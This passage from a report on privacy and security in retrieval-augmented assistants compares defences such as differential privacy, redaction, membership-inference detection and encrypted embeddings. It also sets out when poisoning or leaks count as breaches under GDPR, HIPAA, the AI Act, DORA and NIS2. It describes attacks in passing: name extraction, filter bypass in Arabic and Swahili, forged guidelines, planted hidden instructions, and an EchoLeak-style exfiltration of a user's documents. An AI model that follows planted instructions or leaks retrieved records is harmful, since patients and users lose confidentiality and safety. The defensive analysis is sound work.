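| Test | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | DP-SynRAG, total ε = 10 | Noise in each answer, ε = 10 per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diseases | 0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 48.9% |
| Film recommendations | 43.6% | 70.8% | 54.1% | 56.8% |
| Quiz questions | 88.2% | 95.1% | 91.2% | 84.9% |

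The ε in the last column is for a single question. The three tests used 1,000, 500 and 102 questions, so the total ε was about 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000. When Mori and colleagues held the total at 20, the method in that column failed completely by the twentieth question.

With 1,000 ordinary questions about the invented diseases, ordinary RAG revealed patients' full names 22 times, compared with an average of 2.4 for DP-SynRAG. With 100 questions designed to extract names, the figures were 81 and 1.

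The method reduces accuracy mainly on rare subjects. In tests with another small model, accuracy was 79% for diseases named in more than 150 documents and under 1% for those named in 30 or fewer. Mori and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since reliable answers about a rare disease would reveal that the collection holds such patients. The method could therefore work for a public assistant that answers questions about common complaints, but not for a specialist looking for a case similar to an unusual one.

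The guarantee is also weaker than it would be with ε = 10 alone, because Mori and colleagues set δ to 0.001 for 8,000 medical records. At that δ, a system could publish an average of eight records in full and still meet the definition. DP-SynRAG does not do this. A smaller δ would strengthen the guarantee, but it would require more noise and probably reduce accuracy.

Building the collection took about 41 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. Adding new records means rebuilding part of it, and each rebuild that reuses old records uses up more of those records' privacy budget. All of these differential-privacy methods are research prototypes that their developers tested on small models.

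### Redaction and copy filters

Redaction removes names, addresses and other identifying details, and several cloud companies sell it as an automatic service. An organisation can redact documents before indexing them, which also protects those details if the index is stolen. But *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in RAG, points out that the system may need personal details to find the right passage. A doctor cannot look up a patient by name if the index contains no names. Redacting after retrieval solves that problem but leaves the details in the index.

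In studies in *Protection Is Not One Event*, the share of relevant documents retrieved fell by up to 35% when names and similar details were removed. A more flexible method still had leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on Enron emails. Excluding passages by their distance from the question reduced copying, but the answers' overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

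Paraphrasing every document is gentler on accuracy than DP-SynRAG's noise may be, but it carries no mathematical guarantee.

An output filter can block copied wording without protecting the facts. In the survey's own experiment, a filter removed any run of eight words that matched a protected source. Copying of 20-token passages fell to zero, but an attacker with three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. Input filters can also miss some attacks. One blocked extraction requests in English, but 7.5% of requests in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili still led to leaks.

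### Detecting membership questions

A man who tests whether a hospital holds his sister's letter asks questions that match that letter unusually well. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, use this in a research method called Mirabel. It compares the question with all n documents, sets aside the highest similarity, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. The threshold is

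τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n), where c = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ))

ρ is the share of ordinary questions that the operator is willing to have flagged by mistake. If the highest similarity between the question and any document exceeds τ, the system hides that document and answers from the others. Refusing to answer would reveal to the attacker that a matching document exists.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 letters, with μ = 0.30, σ = 0.05 and ρ = 5%. The threshold is then about 0.55, so the system would hide a letter that scored 0.80, even from the sister's own doctor, who has a good reason to ask a precise question. The method therefore suits a public assistant better than one used by clinical staff. It may also fail to protect a letter that has a near-identical copy, because hiding one leaves the other available.

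Choi and colleagues stress that the extra work is small because the system has already computed the similarities. That holds for an exhaustive search, but large vector databases usually save time by comparing a question with only some of their embeddings, so they would need to estimate μ and σ from a sample.

### Encrypted and isolated search

Cloud databases routinely encrypt stored files, which protects the data if a disk is stolen, but the server normally decrypts the embeddings to search them. Some newer methods alter the embeddings while keeping them searchable. In one study in *Protection Is Not One Event*, this cut the quality score of the text Vec2Text reconstructed from embeddings from 83 to 12 out of 100.

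A low leakage score may only mean that the attack was weak. In a test on clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered almost nothing even from unprotected embeddings, so the test could not show whether the defence worked.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* describes related schemes that give each group of users its own secret rotation of the embeddings. A question rotated for one group then matches only that group's documents. But a rotation leaves the angles between documents unchanged:

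cos(Rq, Rp) = cos(q, p)

where R is now the rotation. A thief could still see which documents resemble one another, and vec2vec, described earlier, exploits that arrangement.

The path a search takes through the index can also reveal links between documents to whoever runs the server. Hiding that path reduced an attacker's recovery of these links from 18.3% to 6.8%, but the search found fewer relevant documents. None of these methods stops leaks through the answer, because the generator still needs the retrieved text in plaintext and can repeat it to the user.

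## When does a failure count as a data breach in law?

A data breach under EU data protection law or US health privacy law must involve information about an identifiable person. Altering a patient's notes is a breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but it may not be one under the US rule. A forged page on fasting contains no personal data, so planting it is not a breach under either, even if the assistant's answer injures a patient. Other laws, including the EU's AI Act, may cover that case, but the Act's security duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

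### Two definitions

Article 4 of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The definition therefore covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

An organisation must record every breach. It must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of one, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The European Commission has proposed relaxing these rules, so that organisations would have 96 hours and would notify the regulator only if a high risk was likely (LexBlog, 2025). The proposal was not yet law on 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

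The US rule comes from HIPAA, which protects health information held by care providers, insurers and their contractors. eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* defines a breach as acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the privacy rules do not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. The definition does not list alteration, which comes under HIPAA's separate Security Rule. That rule requires organisations to protect electronic health records from improper changes and classes unauthorised modification as a "security incident", but a security incident does not by itself oblige a hospital to tell its patients.

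Under the breach rule, a hospital must treat an impermissible disclosure as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Accountable's *45 CFR 164.400 Explained* lists factors for judging that probability, including who received the information, whether they acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

The table applies both definitions to four cases.

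| Case | GDPR | HIPAA breach rule |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows a nurse the wrong patient's note | Probably a breach if she had no right to read it, but perhaps not one to report | Probably not a breach if she acted in good faith and the information went no further |
| An outsider infers that a named person's record is in the collection | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Someone alters patient notes that the assistant then uses | Breach, if security failed | Probably a breach if an outsider also read the notes; otherwise unsettled |
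| Someone forges a guideline that contains no personal data | Not a breach | Not a breach |

### The wrong patient's note

A nurse might ask about one Mrs Khan and get an answer drawn from another Mrs Khan's notes. HIPAA's definition of a breach excludes unintentional access by a staff member acting in good faith and within their authority, if no further impermissible use or disclosure follows. This exclusion fits a nurse who notices the mistake and closes the answer, but not one who pastes the text into a discharge letter and hands it to the wrong patient.

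The GDPR's definition has no such exception. If the nurse had no right to see the note, the hospital has probably had a breach, although it may not have to report it if she is bound by confidentiality and the note went no further. If she is entitled to read every note on the ward, it is less clear that security failed. The hospital may instead have failed in its separate GDPR duty of accuracy. The error could still be dangerous, since she might give a patient the other Mrs Khan's medicine.

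### An inference about a named person

Neither definition mentions inference. In membership inference, an outsider works out whether a record is in the database without opening it, and every answer may look harmless. But the fact that a named person is a patient at a cancer clinic is health information, and HIPAA's general definition of disclosure includes divulging information "in any manner".

The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted health data broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though customers might be buying for someone else. An uncertain inference may therefore still fall under the GDPR. However, the case was not about what counts as a breach.

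DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, lists membership inference among the attacks on RAG data that organisations must take into account. This weakens the argument a hospital could make that, because the assistant answered as designed, the hospital's security did not fail. Under HIPAA, the hospital could argue that the outsider never viewed the record, and the patient's lawyer could answer that the outsider acquired the one fact that mattered.

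The risk assessment should take into account how strong an inference the attacker can make. If only 15% of the letters an attack flags are really in a clinic's collection, as in the earlier example, the attacker has learned little about any one person. Someone who gets the assistant to fill in the missing drug, dose and date from a particular letter has learned much more. The hospital may never notice either attack, and the GDPR's 72 hours start only when it does.

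### Altered notes and forged guidelines

If an intruder changes "allergic to penicillin" to "no known allergies" in a patient's notes, this is almost certainly a breach under the GDPR, because it is an unlawful alteration of personal data. The risk is high enough that the hospital would normally have to tell the patient as well as the regulator. It is less certain that a breach has occurred if an employee with permission to edit the notes makes the change, because the hospital might dispute that its security failed.

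Under HIPAA, whether changing a record counts as a breach depends largely on how the change was made. An intruder who opens a patient's chart to edit it has accessed protected information, but someone who sends a false message through a patient portal may add text to the notes without reading any of them. In its 2016 guidance on ransomware, the US health department treats records that an attacker has encrypted as acquired, because the attacker has taken control of them. It is unclear whether inserting one false sentence would also count as taking control.

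A forged guideline falls outside both definitions, although it could mislead staff about many more patients than one altered note. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity partly fills this gap. It applies to many hospitals, and its definition of an incident covers damage to the integrity or authenticity of any data, not only personal data. These hospitals must report significant incidents, starting with an early warning within 24 hours.

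### Is a knowledge base "training data"?

Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires measures "where appropriate" against attacks on "the training data set (data poisoning)". The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, in the definition the Future of Life Institute reproduces beside the Article. Adding a page to a knowledge base does not change any parameters, so on the ordinary reading a knowledge base is not training data unless the organisation also uses its documents to train the retriever or the generator.

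Other parts of the Article probably do cover it. Paragraph 5 begins with a general duty to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". An outsider who plants a forged guideline is making such an attempt. The same paragraph mentions inputs designed to make a model err, and the Act's definition of input data is broad enough to include retrieved passages.

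An employee with permission to edit the guidelines may not be an "unauthorised third party". In that case, a regulator might have to rely on the duty of accuracy in paragraph 1 or the duty of resilience to errors and faults in paragraph 4. Paragraph 4 also best fits an outdated guideline that nobody planted.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) supports a broad reading. It treats the list of attacks in paragraph 5 as non-exhaustive and counts databases among a system's components. It also proposes that a weakness is specific to AI if it would disappear when a program with fixed rules replaced the model. Hidden instructions would meet this test, because such a program would not follow them. A false fasting time might not meet it, because an ordinary keyword search could show the nurse the same forged page. The false fasting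 time would still come under the general duty, which applies to all "system vulnerabilities".

Technical standards may settle part of the question. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard for the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, says that data poisoning includes "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". However, its scope clause repeats the Act's narrower wording. Its definition of a confidentiality attack gives training data, model parameters and system prompts as examples, but not the knowledge base. If the Commission accepts the final standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply. The draft may still change, and a standard cannot widen the Act.

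Another gap, as Nolte and colleagues point out, is that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 also requires organisational ones. This matters for RAG because reviewing new documents, for example by requiring a second pharmacist's approval, is an organisational measure. The draft standard covers both technical and organisational measures.

### Which systems, and from when?

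Most assistants that search a company's files are not high-risk under the Act. A system that evaluates people's creditworthiness generally is, and so is medical software that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the requirements for both:

| System | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
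| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect public hospitals.

The Commission can also limit some of these duties where product laws already give equivalent protection. It must set out the details by 2 August 2027, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, gives the year as 2028. This reform moved machinery to a category exempt from most of the Act's direct requirements, but did not move medical devices.

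### Guidance written for RAG

DSK expects that RAG will often protect integrity and confidentiality better than a model alone, because a hospital can restrict access to a document in the vector database and can correct or delete it when a patient exercises their rights. The hospital cannot reliably do either for facts stored in a model's parameters.

An organisation needs a legal basis for embedding and storing personal data. It should give staff roles that match the purpose of their search, keep different customers' or departments' data apart, remove personal details it does not need, and check regularly that its documents are current and complete. DSK advises against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources and considers that web search regularly fails to meet its requirements for lawful, suitable and accurate data. Letting an assistant search both patient files and the open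 web would be hard to reconcile with this guidance.

DSK also warns that the model may combine personal data from the knowledge base with facts about the same person from its training. Combining them could breach the rule that organisations may use data only for the purpose they collected it for, and the answer might not show that it had happened.

The guidance cites PoisonedRAG as an attack on RAG data, but its glossary defines data poisoning only as an attack on training data. The guidance does not discuss when poisoning or inference becomes a breach that an organisation must report.

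In *AI in a nutshell 1*, Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD) expects no disclosure of internal information to other users of the same model if the operator separates customers strictly and configures the system properly. That may be right about leaks between customers, but such separation would not prevent an attack like EchoLeak, which sent out an authorised user's own documents.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, discussed RAG in its *TechSonar 2025* report. That report surveys emerging technologies and does not set rules for reporting breaches.

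### Clinical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Under federal law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports recommendations to a health professional.
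4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

An assistant that answers nurses' questions and cites its guidelines could qualify, but a system that interprets X-rays or advises patients directly would not.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. The agency said it generally would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The fourth condition offers little protection against poisoning if the basis for the recommendation is forged. The exemption also does not affect a hospital's duties under HIPAA.

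### Rules for banks

EU banks have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. Its definition of an incident covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a bank's systems and harm either its services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, personal or not. If an intruder changes a company's debt from £1.2 billion to £2.1 billion in a bank's research index, that could be an incident under DORA but not a personal data breach.

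Under DORA, the bank has to report only major incidents. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as the services and number of clients affected, so one wrong answer that an analyst catches would probably not count. The bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. DORA is also a poor fit for false news on an outside website, because the bank's own systems may be working normally when they index it.

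US banking regulators similarly require a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious computer-security incident has occurred. Their definition of a computer-security incident includes actual harm to the integrity of information.

### Who answers for what?

The organisation that deploys an assistant usually has to notify regulators and the people affected, even if a vendor's mistake caused the failure. The table shows how responsibilities are usually divided when a hospital or bank buys an assistant from a software vendor that uses another company's model.

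| | Hospital or bank | Software vendor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR** | Secures the data and notifies the regulator and, if the risk is high, the people affected | Secures the data it handles and tells its customer about breaches without undue delay | Has similar duties if it receives personal data on the vendor's behalf |
| **HIPAA** (hospitals) | Notifies patients and the health department | Notifies the hospital | Notifies the vendor, if it handles patient information |
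| **AI Act** (high-risk systems) | Follows the instructions for use and monitors the system | Meets Article 15 | Gives the vendor the information and technical access it needs |
| **DORA** (EU banks) | Remains fully responsible and reports major incidents | Meets the security terms in its contract | Meets its contract's terms as a supplier or subcontractor |

These roles can change. If the hospital runs an open model on its own computers, the model's developer never receives the patients' data, so it normally has no breach to report. If the vendor uses patients' questions to improve its own products, it takes on the GDPR's main responsibilities for that use.

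Under the AI Act, a hospital that turns a general assistant into a high-risk system can become its legal provider and have to meet Article 15 itself. The original vendor must then help, unless it clearly ruled out this use. Suppliers to high-risk systems must normally agree in writing what help they will give. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended text, this requirement does not apply to free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. A vendor that builds on an open-source retriever may therefore have nobody to ask for help if the retriever has a flaw.

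None of these divisions identifies who decides what enters the knowledge base. A European security standard for AI, EN 304 223, comes closer. According to the AI Standards Hub, it distinguishes "data custodians" from developers and system operators. In a hospital, the custodian might be the pharmacist who approves the fasting guideline, while the IT department runs the assistant.
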